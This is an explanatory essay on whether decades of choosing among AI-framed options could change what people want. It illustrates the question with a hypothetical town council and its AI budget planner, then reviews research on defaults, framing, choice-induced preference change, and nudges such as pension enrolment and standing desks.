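# How decades of choosing among AI-framed options could change what people want

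## What would it mean for AI-framed choices to change what people want?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly supply the options people choose from. A music service selects the songs a listener sees first, and a planning program can draft the budgets a town hall votes on. Psychologists and economists have measured many times how the way options are presented affects which one people pick. Over years of choosing from lists drawn up by AI, people might also come to want the kind of thing those lists tend to offer, and go on wanting it after the lists are gone.

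No study has followed people through decades of AI-framed choices, so whether such choices change what people want is an open question. The evidence has to come from experiments on single decisions, economic research on how tastes and institutions develop, and short trials of repeated AI use. A testable definition of "changing what people want" is needed before any of this evidence can support or contradict the idea.

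### Preferences, ends and means

A preference is a ranking of outcomes or options that guides a person's choices. People usually compare things by what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they intend to keep warm or build a shelter. The wood is a means to warmth, which is closer to an end, something a person wants for its own sake.

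People's preferences among means to a goal ordinarily change with their beliefs about the facts. Someone offered two lottery tickets won't care which they get, but will care a great deal if told that the left one has the winning number, though they wanted the money all along. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, a paper on AI and changing preferences, cite psychological research in which people keep the same goal but change how they pursue it as circumstances change. This section is about changes in the goals themselves.

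### Option sets, frames and defaults

An option set is the alternatives presented to a person, including their order, wording and default. A restaurant menu is an example. A framing effect is a difference in choice caused by how the same options are described or arranged. In the best-known case, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people view a medical treatment more favorably when told how many patients survive it than when told how many die, although the odds are identical. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, such as the automatic renewal of a magazine subscription.

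Defaults influence even grave decisions. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave seriously ill patients real advance directives, the legal forms in which people state what care they want if they can no longer speak for themselves. Some forms had comfort-oriented care already ticked, some had life-extending care ticked, and some had nothing ticked. Among patients given the comfort default, 77 percent chose comfort care, compared with 61 percent of those given the blank form and 43 percent of those given the life-extension default. A larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), found the same ordering, with 63.5, 49.5 and 37.5 percent choosing comfort care among the 264 patients who returned valid forms. The defaults changed what patients chose on paper, but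 later time in hospital and quality of life did not differ between groups.

### A council and its planner

Suppose a town council writes down its goals at the start of a thirty-year period. Its top priority is giving residents places to meet, followed by short journeys and modest upkeep costs. Each autumn an AI planner, meaning an AI system that draws up the options people choose from, starts from last year's budget and produces three plans. The roads plan moves two percent of the library and youth club's money into road repair. The steady plan keeps the split unchanged. The library plan moves the same sum from road repair to the library and youth club. The roads plan is always listed first, is labeled "recommended", and takes effect if the council doesn't vote in time.

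Thirty years later, the library and youth club get little more than half their old funding, and the council routinely votes for the roads plan.

The councillors' wants may not have changed at all. On this explanation, called repeated bias, they still put places to meet first, but each autumn the label and the default tip them towards the roads plan. The push doesn't have to grow for its effects to add up, because each budget starts from the last one. If spending on places to meet falls by two percent a year, about 55 percent of it remains after thirty years (0.98³⁰). So a large drift in the town's spending is not evidence of a large drift in what the council wants.

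New beliefs could also change what people choose without changing what they want. Perhaps attendance figures persuaded the councillors that the youth club stood empty most evenings, and that a better road to the sports hall in the next town would bring more people together. They still want to bring people together, but have changed their minds about how to do it. Even if their new belief is false and came from the planner's own forecasts, it is still a belief, and better figures would correct it.

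Alternatively, the councillors' preferences may have changed, so that they now rank short journeys and low upkeep above places to meet. A preference change here means a shift in what a person wants that lasts after the frame is gone and that new facts don't explain.

The explanations can also apply at different times. Bias may explain the votes of the first ten years and conviction those of the last ten. People who worry about AI-framed choice have roughly this shift in mind.

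These biases affect elected officials too, despite their expertise. In the experiments in *Nonrepresentative representatives* (2018), politicians stuck more than other people did to policies presented as the status quo, and framing strongly affected how they weighed risks. *Understanding Micro-Level Budgeting Behavior* (2025) covers a situation closer to that of the imaginary council. In its five experiments with 1,825 municipal budgeters in the Netherlands, irrelevant budget labels and an emphasis on gains changed how the budgeters wanted to spend public money.

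Local tax policy in Portugal shows how easily an observer outside the laboratory could misread such votes. Portuguese municipalities may keep up to five percent of the income tax that the state collects from their residents, and any part of that share they do not keep goes back to the taxpayers. Before a reform in 2013, a municipality that named no rate received the full five percent; since then it has received nothing. Municipalities could choose any rate from zero to five percent both before and after the reform. In *On Defaults, Framing, and Local Tax Policy*, Bruns and Lopes da Fonseca (2023) examined all 278 mainland municipalities over twelve years. Only after the reform did right-leaning councils in closely fought towns set rates about one percentage point below those of their left-leaning counterparts. Bruns and Lopes da Fonseca argue that the new default made the tax look like the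 council's own decision, so politicians facing a close election moved towards what their voters already wanted. If so, the votes could change without any change in how people ranked their ends, and an observer who concluded that right-leaning councils had come to dislike the tax could be mistaken.

### Telling the explanations apart

Thirty years of voting records alone cannot show what a council wants, because a council that wants roads and chooses well can leave exactly the same record as one that wants a library and chooses badly. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite a formal result by their co-author Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. It shows that an observer cannot work out both what a person prefers and how rationally the person chooses from behaviour alone, without some assumption about what rational choice would look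 like.

So someone has to intervene and watch what the council does. One test removes the frame by presenting the same three plans in random order, with no label and no default. Another holds the facts fixed by asking the councillors to vote as if the youth club were as full as they believed it was in year one. A third offers a choice outside the range the planner usually presents, such as whether to turn an empty mill that a resident has left to the town into a meeting hall or a car park.

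| Explanation | Without the frame | With year-one facts, frame still in place | The empty mill, with no frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated bias | Votes return to the year-one ranking | Roads plan still wins | Meeting hall |
| New beliefs | Roads plan still wins | Votes return to the year-one ranking | Meeting hall, unless the new beliefs apply to halls too |
| Changed preferences | Roads plan still wins | Roads plan still wins | Car park |

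Identifying a preference change requires reading the columns together. A vote for roads without the frame could equally reflect new beliefs, and a vote for roads on the year-one facts could reflect repeated bias. A council has plausibly come to want something else only if it keeps voting for roads under both conditions and then applies the same ranking to the mill.

Real tests would be messier than the table. They require an unframed vote from the first year as a baseline, which hardly anyone thinks to record. They also have to compare the same people over time. Most of the councillors in year thirty were not there in year one, and a council's votes can change because its members were replaced, even if no individual wants anything new.

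There is also no perfectly neutral way to lay out three plans, because one of them has to come first. Halpern and colleagues' blank form listed comfort care first for everybody, and they note that their comparison may therefore understate the default's effect. The usual solution is to compare frames with each other. If half the councillors get the roads plan as the default and the other half get the library plan, the gap between the two halves' choices measures the frame's effect. In the 2013 trial that gap was 34 percentage points.

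Telling people about a frame does not remove it. After the patients in that trial had returned their forms, an investigator telephoned them, explained the defaults, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Of 95 patients, two reconsidered. One named a different person to act for him but left his care choices alone; the other never sent in a new form. The default may have given these patients a durable preference, but inertia could also explain the result, because a valid form needed two witnesses or a notary and leaving things as they were was much easier. A single phone call also cannot show whether the choice would have lasted.

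### Why the difference matters

Repeated bias and changed preferences call for different remedies. If the council suffers from repeated bias, the town can shuffle the plans, delete the label and expect different votes at the next budget, though the library's lost funding will take longer to restore because it has to come back two percent at a time. If the councillors' preferences have changed, the same reform will achieve nothing, because they will still pick the roads plan and see no problem to fix.

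Asking people whether they are satisfied will reveal little about whether their wants have changed. In the 2013 trial, the defaults changed many patients' choices, but average satisfaction with end-of-life planning was above 4.5 out of 5 in every group, with no significant difference between groups. If satisfaction scores don't reveal the effect of a default, they are unlikely to reveal a change in what people want, because people whose wants have moved towards what they are getting have good reason to be satisfied.

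An economist might object that changed preferences do not belong on the list, because standard rational choice theory treats preferences over fundamental outcomes as fixed and attributes every observed change to new information. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2011) grant that this is elegant but think it too narrow. Their examples include a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a person who drops racist attitudes after befriending a new neighbour. Such people may learn something, but it seems forced to attribute the whole change to learning. People can also lose a concern without losing the information behind it. A poor person who grows rich, for example, may stop caring about the features of a policy that matter to the poor while still remembering every fact about poverty.

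Their model makes the idea precise. Every option has a position on several dimensions, and only some of these, the salient set S, move the person at a given time. Dietrich and List assume, roughly, that people are indifferent between options that match on every salient dimension, and that a newly salient dimension can alter a preference only between options that differ on it. Given at least three dimensions that are able to sway the person, they prove that the preferences then take a simple additive form:

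u_S(x) = Σ v_j(x_j), summing over the dimensions j in S

Here x_j is option x's position on dimension j, and v_j is the value the person puts on that position. In the council example, with invented numbers, the roads plan scores 5 for journeys, 4 for upkeep and 1 for places to meet, while the library plan scores 2, 3 and 8. When all three dimensions are salient, the library plan wins by 13 to 10. If places to meet is no longer salient, the roads plan wins by 9 to 5, even though no councillor has learned or forgotten anything about either plan.

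Suppose the planner's summary sheet has columns for journeys and upkeep but none for places to meet. If councillors overlook places to meet for an evening, that is a framing effect, but if they still ignore them years later, when given a sheet with all three columns, their preferences have changed. By design, the model does not explain why a dimension starts or stops mattering to a person. It shows that preference change without new information is a coherent idea, but experiments are needed to find out whether an AI planner's summary sheets could cause it.

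### Stored or constructed?

So far we have assumed that the council had a definite ranking in year one, which the frame either hid or altered. This fits the view that people store preferences and reveal them by choosing. Economists have often inferred preferences directly from choices in this way. On the stored view, a frame obscures a preference, and removing the frame shows the preference that was there before.

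Many psychologists think people construct at least some of their preferences as they choose. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people rank options differently depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price them, which would be surprising if people drew all three answers from the same stored list. Halpern and colleagues favour the constructed view for end-of-life care, which people rarely make decisions about and have little chance of learning whether they chose well. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* offers further evidence from cancer patients in China: 32.6 percent chose comfort care when it was the default, compared with 16.3 percent when the corresponding form had no default.

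Neither view has to cover every case. When the United States introduced its Medicare drug plans, the default had a $250 yearly deductible, but most people knew they wanted no deductible and went out of their way to pick a plan without one. In other cases, a person's ranking of options may have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes gaps that reflection would close in only one way from gaps that it could close in several. A councillor might be sure that the library matters more than a new car park but have no view on whether drainage matters more than cycle paths.

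For the council's unsettled rankings, the test without the frame loses some of its meaning, since there is no earlier preference for the votes to return to. An apparent change of preference could be the councillor's first preference, formed under the planner's label. But a preference constructed this way need not last. If people build a preference afresh each time, they will build a different one under next year's frame, and thirty years of roads votes will have no lasting effect on what they want. For the effect to last, the constructed preferences must persist. One possible mechanism is choice-induced preference change, in which choosing an option makes a person like it more. On a larger scale, the economist Samuel Bowles has argued that markets and other institutions shape what people value.

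Franklin and colleagues treat that further step as a research subject, which they call Preference Science. They argue that behaviour feeds back into preference, so a system that changes what people do may also change what they want, whether or not its designers intended it. This is their reply to people who design defaults and prompts, who often defend them by saying that they only influence behaviour and leave every option open. In their framework, the surroundings in which people choose, their skills and their past behaviour all affect preference. They define preference broadly, as any mental process that produces liking or disliking, which includes habits and passing emotions that the council's tests would keep separate. Their article contains no experiment. They call for studies that measure preference itself as the main outcome, whereas most work on recommendation systems measures clicks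 and purchases.

Changing what people want is not necessarily bad. Schools try to change what children want, and most parents would want a teacher to curb a pupil's taste for bullying. Kanwal and Tran, who also propose limits on AI influence, trace the idea to Aristotle, who held that moral education trains desire through habit. Franklin and colleagues add that people have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing to lose a prejudice, and about how their preferences form. Many people would accept coming to want something through learning but reject coming to want the same thing through a process hidden from them. The tests above would not distinguish between two councils that both came to put roads first, one after years of argument with residents and the other because a summary sheet was missing a column.

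## Does choosing an option make people want it more?

If picking the roads plan made the imaginary councillors like it slightly more, they could come to want roads without learning anything new about them and without the planner persuading them. Psychologists have studied this effect, called choice-induced preference change, since 1956, but for most of that time they relied on an experiment that could not measure it properly.

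### Rate, choose, rate again

The psychologist Jack Brehm devised the experiment, which researchers call the free-choice paradigm. A participant first rates a set of things, such as household objects, by how much she likes them. The experimenter then picks out two that she rated about equally and asks her to choose one. Finally, she rates the whole set again. Typically the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Psychologists call the widening gap "spreading" and calculate it like this:

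spread = (change in rating of the chosen item) − (change in rating of the rejected item)

A woman might rate a toaster and a lamp 5 each, choose the toaster, and then rate it 6 and the lamp 4.5. The toaster's rating rose by 1 and the lamp's fell by 0.5, so the spread is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5.

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, review half a century of such experiments. The experiments used music albums, jobs and political candidates, and their participants included people with amnesia, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. Spreading appeared repeatedly, and it was larger after a hard choice between similar items than after an easy one.

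Two theories explain why choosing an option might make people want it more. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a close choice leaves people uncomfortable because they have given up the good points of one option and accepted the bad points of the other. They ease the discomfort by deciding that the chosen option was better all along. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes that people often infer what they like from what they do, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes, so the effect could occur without discomfort. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who remembers buying a certain shampoo, concludes that she must like it, and buys it again. She has forgotten that she was in a hurry the first time, or that the shampoo was on special offer.

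### Spreading without any change of preference

More than fifty years after Brehm's experiment, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that people whose preferences never change can produce the same result.

Suppose a woman rates two art prints at 5 each. If she rated them many times, she would give the first print 5.4 on average and the second 4.6. Those averages are her true values, and they stay fixed throughout. Her ratings are noisy, and this time she rated the first print a little too low and the second a little too high. When she has to choose, she will probably take the first print because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will average 5.4 and 4.6. The chosen print has gained 0.4 and the rejected one has lost 0.4, so the experimenter records a spread of 0.8.

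She will sometimes choose the print she likes less, and the expected spread is then −0.8. But the average spread stays above zero as long as she picks her real favourite more than half the time. If she picks it four times in five, the average is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48. The average is positive because the experimenter uses her choice to decide which print counts as "chosen", and that choice carries information about her tastes that the first ratings missed.

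The same mistake is easier to see in an experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom ran with four-year-olds. The children had rated three stickers, A, B and C, equally. Those who picked A over B then chose between B and C, and took B only 37 percent of the time. The mistake is to conclude that rejecting B had put them off it. Children who never changed their minds would take B about a third of the time, because picking A over B fits three of the six possible orders of preference (ABC, ACB and CAB), and B beats C only in ABC.

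Chen and Risen then measured the problem directly. Eighty students at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen art prints and chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half ranked the prints again after choosing, as in Brehm's design. The other half ranked them twice before choosing, so the choice could not have affected either ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so most of the apparent effect of choosing was present even in students who had not yet chosen.

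Each student in that study made a dozen choices and took home only one poster, so perhaps no single choice mattered enough to cause dissonance. In a second study, Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would certainly get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 for those who chose after it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

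Izuma and Murayama reproduced the artefact by simulating participants with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The ratings of the chosen and rejected options moved clearly apart after close choices but hardly at all after easy ones, a pattern researchers had long taken as a sign of dissonance.

### A faulty proof

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that fixed preferences will always produce positive spreading in this experiment. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* showed that the proof is incorrect in general. The proof assumes that if someone first rates one item D points above another, the expected gap the second time is also D. But ratings are noisy, and a large gap is often partly due to chance. Suppose ratings are always within one point of the true values, and someone whose true values are 4 and 1 happens to rate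 the items 5 and 0. Her second ratings will be 3 points apart on average, so if she chooses the item she prefers, the expected spread is 3 − 5 = −2. When the initial gap is wide enough, the options can appear to move closer together even though her preferences are fixed.

The example of the two prints still holds, because Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that, under mild assumptions, the spurious spread is always positive when the first ratings are equal. They agree that the classic experiment is flawed, but they don't think its results are worthless. If noise alone can make the spread positive or negative, decades of positive results from unequally rated pairs suggest a real effect, unless researchers left the negative results unpublished.

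This argument vindicates less of the old evidence than it may seem to. Experimenters favoured close pairs because close choices should cause the most dissonance, and the artefact runs in the expected direction for those pairs. Chen and Risen also measured 1.75 places of spreading with prints two ranks apart, a result that doesn't depend on the proof. Experiments that fixed the flaw provide better evidence.

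### Repairing the experiment

One way to remove the artefact is to use Chen and Risen's second group as a control and subtract its spread. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, did this with 123 people rating snacks. The spread was 5.03 points for people who chose between the two ratings and 2.64 for people who chose after both. So about half of the raw effect was artefact, and the other half appeared only when people chose before the second rating.

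Another solution is to keep people's tastes from guiding the choice. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told participants that the study was about subliminal decisions. The names of two holiday destinations would supposedly flash up too fast to read, and participants had to press a button for the one they preferred. Only strings of symbols actually appeared, for two milliseconds. The screen then showed two destinations, with a star over the one the participant had "chosen". The 21 participants later rated these destinations higher than before, while their ratings of the "rejected" ones didn't change. In two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, a computer openly made the choice and participants pressed a button to confirm it, and their ratings didn't change. The blind-choice result is modest, since the difference between chosen and rejected destinations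 wasn't statistically significant, but existing preferences cannot explain it.

In a third design, which Alós-Ferrer developed with other colleagues, two equally rated items are paired with different items rather than with each other. One is paired with something the person likes less, so they will probably choose it, and the other with something they like more, so they will probably reject it. Izuma and Murayama think some of the artefact can remain when researchers discard pairs in which people didn't make the expected choice. However, the effect still appeared in a check that kept every pair.

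Izuma and Murayama pooled the four usable results they had in 2013 and found an effect size of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.) Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs that avoid the artefact, and found d = 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. With two bell-shaped groups of scores, a d of 0.40 puts the average member of one group above about 66 percent of the other. They found no sign that publication bias explained the result. The effect looks real, though smaller than the older studies suggested.

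### No effect with lotteries

In most of these experiments, people reported how much they liked things, often things they would never receive. Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing also changes later choices when money is at stake. They preregistered their experiment, committing to a design and analysis before collecting data, and paid participants according to their choices.

One of their lotteries gave a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and otherwise paid £1.50. Some participants first saw it next to a copy with worse odds, so they took it. Others saw it next to a copy with better odds, so they turned it down. (In other versions, the prizes differed instead of the odds.) Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that gave a 38 percent chance of £3.70 and otherwise paid £1.70. The new lottery was less risky but paid slightly less on average. If choosing something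 makes people want it, those who had taken the original lottery should have picked it more often in the second round than those who had turned it down.

People who had earlier chosen the original lotteries were not noticeably more likely to pick them. Over eight such pairs, they picked them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had earlier turned them down and 6.06 for people who had never seen them. The main comparison covered 586 people, after Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded anyone who ever took a plainly worse lottery. A sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed an effect as large as 0.40, but it could have missed one well below 0.2.

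The kind of choice probably accounts for much of the disagreement. People don't feel torn about taking better odds, so they have no dissonance to relieve, and they learn little about their own tastes from preferring more money to less. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that they tested choices without a trade-off and that choices with one might work differently. Ratings still changed after the blind choices, even though those choices also revealed nothing about people's tastes. But those participants thought they were expressing a preference, whereas the lottery players knew they were just taking the better deal.

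The options differed too. A buyer who knows a lottery's odds and prizes knows everything about it, but someone who sees "Greece" or "Thailand" on a screen has to imagine most of the holiday, so their liking for it can change more easily. If people construct some preferences as they go, any effect of choosing should be strongest for options that leave the most to imagine. Another possibility is that choosing changes the ratings people give without changing what they would pay for. A test that combined real trade-offs with real payments would help settle that.

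Choosing a town budget is like choosing a lottery in that the sums are exact, but like choosing a holiday in that councillors must judge for themselves how much a youth club is worth compared with a smoother road.

### Changing one's mind while deciding

According to dissonance theory, preferences change after a choice. Lee and Daunizeau think at least part of the change happens before it, while people are still deciding. On their account, people start with only a rough idea of how much they like each snack. A close choice makes them think harder and notice things they had overlooked, until one option seems better and they pick it. People who were already sure of their ratings should then show less spreading, and people who ended up confident in their choice should show more. Both predictions held in the snack experiment. Lee and Daunizeau argue that dissonance theory would predict the reverse,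 although they admit that nobody had spelled out its predictions on these points before.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, looked for the change as it happened. Their 178 participants also chose between snacks, and most rated both snacks on sliders while deciding. The two ratings had already moved apart by the time people reported a choice. When the ratings moved further apart, decisions tended to be faster, more confident and more consistent. When participants rated the snacks again shortly afterwards, some, but not all, of this added difference had disappeared. Lee and Holyoak also cite earlier experiments in which such shifts faded over about ten days, or within fifteen minutes when people did other tasks in between.

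If this account is right, some spreading is people finding out what they like, which seems harmless. But what they notice while comparing options depends partly on what is in front of them. The imaginary summary sheet with no column for places to meet would make councillors less likely to think of such places while they were comparing two close plans and deciding which considerations mattered.

### After three years

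*Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) provides the best-known evidence that the effect can last. Participants rated 80 holiday destinations, chose between pairs of them, and rated them again a few minutes later and once more after two and a half to three years. After difficult choices, between two destinations they had rated equally, participants rated the one they had picked higher than before, and the increase was still present years later. Ratings did not rise in this way after easy choices or when a computer chose for the participants.

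Only 18 of the original 39 participants came back, nine who had made their own choices and nine from the computer-choice group. In samples this small, only large differences reach statistical significance, so any significant effect is likely to be overestimated.

Izuma and Murayama raise a problem with how the study controlled for the artefact. The computer-choice group made their own choices at the very end, about three years after their first ratings. Choices made so much later may reflect people's original tastes less closely, so the comparison may underestimate the artefact. Sharot and colleagues also reported a significant difference between the two groups straight after the choice but not at the follow-up, and the claim of a lasting effect depends on the follow-up comparison. They did find no detectable change in the overall pattern over time, but with nine people in each group they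 could have missed a considerable change.

The participants also had not gone on the holidays. Sharot and colleagues point to a 1971 study by Vroom and Deci of business school graduates and their jobs, in which the chosen job lost its extra appeal as the graduates experienced it, but the rejected options stayed devalued. Councillors who vote for a roads plan will get to use the roads. If they respond as the graduates did, their enthusiasm for the plan might fade with use, while the library plan would stay less attractive than before the vote.

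### One choice after another

These experiments test the effect of a single choice. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, built a model of how the effect might accumulate. They propose that people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices, because they want the two to be coherent. In the model, each option has a position on several attributes, and the person has a favourite position on each. The closer an option lies to that favourite point, the more attractive it is:

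attraction of option i = −γ √(Σ w_j (o_ij − p_j)²)

Here o_ij is option i's position on attribute j, p_j is the position the person likes best, and w_j is the attention the person pays to that attribute. γ controls how reliably the person picks the closest option. After every choice, the model shifts p_j and w_j slightly in the direction that would have made that choice more likely.

Hornsby and Love ran the model through 10,000 choices between two kinds of option, which they compare to two beers that taste alike but come in different colours of packaging. The simulated person began with no preference, and neither kind was better. A few early choices happened to go to one kind, which made it more likely to be chosen again, and the model ended up strongly preferring it. The preference shifted most on the attribute that separated the options, which in the beer example is the colour of the packaging.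 Hornsby and Love expect real preferences to become less extreme than the model's, because real options overlap more and because people's choices are often interrupted, as when a shop runs out or a person develops an allergy.

One experiment tested part of the idea on people. About a thousand participants designed a toy robot and then met a second robot built from the features they had turned down. Both robots turned round to reveal random patterns on their backs. Participants liked the pattern unique to their own robot best, then the pattern both robots shared, and the pattern unique to the other robot least. Their preference had spread to something that played no part in the original choice. However, the second robot was frowning, and participants had been warned that it disliked their design, so some may have disliked it for those reasons rather than because they had rejected its features.

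In the other experiment, participants in the United States voted for one of two fictional political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed opposite views on abortion, immigration or trade, which the computer had assigned at random. On a scale from 1 (most left-wing) to 100 (most right-wing), the median answer was 56 among people whose candidate turned out to be right-wing and 39 among those whose candidate turned out to be left-wing. The difference was large among participants who identified as Republicans (82 against 49.5) but small and not statistically significant among Democrats (40 against 31.5).

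People gave these answers seconds after voting, with the candidates' faces beside the slider and a question that referred to "your candidate". Some of the shift may have been loyalty that would fade within hours. Hornsby and Love's evidence on longer periods is indirect. They cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. But habit formation, in which past consumption raises the desire for more, could produce the same pattern.

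### A shortlist from an AI planner

None of these experiments involved an AI planner, so applying them to one is an inference. A competent planner removes the obviously bad options and lets people choose among a few good ones that are hard to tell apart. The effect appears under those conditions, when people make a close choice themselves and are not yet sure how much they value each option. Ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. Letting humans make the final decision is a common safeguard against AI taking over decisions, and it may also be the arrangement in which choosing most changes what they want.

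The same reasoning suggests that the planner's tools would affect preferences differently. If the roads plan takes effect because the council failed to vote, the councillors have not chosen anything, and their preferences should stay much the same. A "recommended" label that tips a close vote could make them want the chosen option more, because they will regard the decision as their own.

Choosing an option strengthens people's preference for it, whichever option it is. If the council picked the roads plan one year and the library plan the next, the shifts would go in opposite directions. A lasting drift would need something to keep the votes going the same way, such as a label that always stays on the same plan. In Hornsby and Love's model, even a temporary push could be enough if it came early, because the first few choices determined which way the preference grew. The model also suggests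 that the council's preferences would change mainly on the features that differ between the listed plans.

The size of any such drift is unknown. An effect of 0.40 from one choice can't simply be multiplied over thirty years, because the shifts might level off, fade between votes or be outweighed by experience of the results. Researchers could test for drift directly by giving two sets of councils the same shortlists of near-equal plans. One set would vote, while in the other the planner would pick a plan at random and the councillors would only confirm it. A year later, both sets would rate all the plans again, without labels and in random order.

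## Do repeated nudges change preferences or only behaviour?

The default is the best-studied way for one party to arrange another's options. It is a nudge, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. Researchers usually stop collecting data when the nudge ends, as Van Rookhuijzen, De Vet and Adriaanse point out in *The Effects of Nudges* (2021), but that is when a change in preference would start to show.

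A nudge that people see every day can keep working, or even work better, without changing what they want. Van Rookhuijzen (2023), in *Nudging for impact*, describes a restaurant that made a vegetarian dish more prominent on its menu. The effect, measured against a second restaurant, grew over three months. This doesn't show that preferences changed, because the customers were not the same people throughout and the new menu was still in use.

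### Getting used to good defaults

In *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’* (2018), the economists Thomas de Haan and Jona Linde tested what happens when a reliable default stops being reliable. Participants repeatedly chose among six options that differed on several attributes, and it was hard to work out which paid most. Every round began with one option preselected. For the first 25 rounds, one group's default was always the highest-paying option, while the other group's was random. After that, both groups had random defaults, so the default was the highest-paying option only about one time in six.

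The first group almost always accepted its defaults while they were good. The second group also chose the default more often than the other options, though it was no better. *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that the first group soon noticed the switch and many stopped taking the default. Even so, the first group followed defaults more than the second and made worse choices as a result. An early version of the study, *Nudge lullaby* (2011), found that the first group did worse even after allowing for a rough measure of effort. It found a significant effect among men but not among women.

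These participants had come to rely more on whoever supplied the options. They still wanted the highest payoff, and they had not come to like any particular option, because the best one depended on the task. De Haan's explanation is that a choice becomes more attractive once people have made it, but here the repeated choice was "take the default". They may also have formed a sensible belief that the defaults were good and been slow to give it up. Or they may have been out of practice at choosing without help, since the other group had spent 25 rounds with unhelpful defaults.

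The same could happen to the imaginary council. If the planner's recommended plan served the council's goals well for ten years, councillors might stop reading the other two. If the planner then got worse, they would still follow it, and the label would influence their votes more than it did in year one. So even a framing effect that grows every year is not evidence that the council wants something new. If the label were removed, councillors who had not compared budgets for a decade might be bad at picking the plan that suited their goals.

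### What people do with the attention they save

Relying on a good default also has benefits. In *The Double Dividend of Nudges*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2024) gave participants 60 seconds a round to divide between two tasks. One paid €0.30 for finding the largest of five sums, with an answer already selected. The other was a memory game that paid €0.03 for each matching pair of numbers, up to €0.30. Some participants got simpler sums, and others got a default that was more often correct. Everyone's instructions stated how reliable their default was.

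| Change to the sums task | Quality of choices on the sums | Quality of choices in the memory game | Attention to the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler sums | +21% | +22% | −39% |
| Better default | +18% | +22% | −26% |

The memory game had not changed, but people played it better because they spent less time on the sums. The sums accounted for 89 percent of the extra earnings from better defaults among the quarter of participants with the least mental capacity to spare, but only 3 percent among the quarter with the most. An evaluator who looked only at the sums would have concluded that the default hardly helped the second group.

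These findings don't require a change in what anyone wanted. People moved their attention to where it earned more. Altmann and colleagues measured the benefit of this shift while the default was good, and de Haan and Linde measured the harm once it no longer was. Councillors who trust the planner with the budget can spend the evening on housing instead, which works well as long as the planner deserves that trust.

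### Pensions after the first choice

The longest record of a default comes from Sweden, which added individual investment accounts to its state pension in 2000, with a default fund for people who did not choose one. In *When Nudges Are Forever*, Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) examined the choices of all 7.3 million savers up to 2016 and concluded that the effects of the original design "seem to last nearly two decades, if not forever". The effects could have faded sooner if savers had put off the decision at first and made it later, as the three economists explain in an Oxford Law Blogs post also titled *When Nudges Are Forever* (2018).

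Inertia is enough to explain the Swedish result. A saver who never thinks about the fund again stays in it, and looks the same in the records as one who has come to prefer it. The choice was also daunting, and Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More* reports the researchers' suggestion that a list of almost 900 funds may have made the default more attractive.

Britain began requiring employers to enrol workers in a pension in 2012, starting with the largest firms, so for some years people moved from firms that enrolled them automatically to smaller firms where they had to sign up. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2019) compared them with people who joined the same small firms in the same year from employers that the rule did not yet cover. Those who came from automatic enrolment were 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to join their new employer's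 pension, though the true gap could be close to zero or as large as 25 points. If automatic enrolment had given them a lasting habit of saving, Choukhmane points out, they should have been more likely to join.

Workers whose last employer had signed them up may have joined less often because they already had some savings, or because they had come to rely on employers and did not think to sign up themselves.

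Later work also finds that the gains fade. Choukhmane's *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (2025) reports that automatic enrolment had raised saving only modestly after 36 months. *Smaller than We Thought?*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, estimates the long-run effect at 0.6 percent of income. The effect is small partly because American workers often leave their jobs and withdraw much of the money when they do.

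### Desks set to standing height

Venema, Kroese and de Ridder (2018), in *I'm still standing*, set the adjustable desks at a Dutch government organisation to standing height for two weeks, with signs asking employees to leave them raised. The share of people standing at work rose from 1.82 percent to 13.13 percent. It was 10.01 percent two weeks after the experiment ended and 7.78 percent after two months, so about half of the increase remained.

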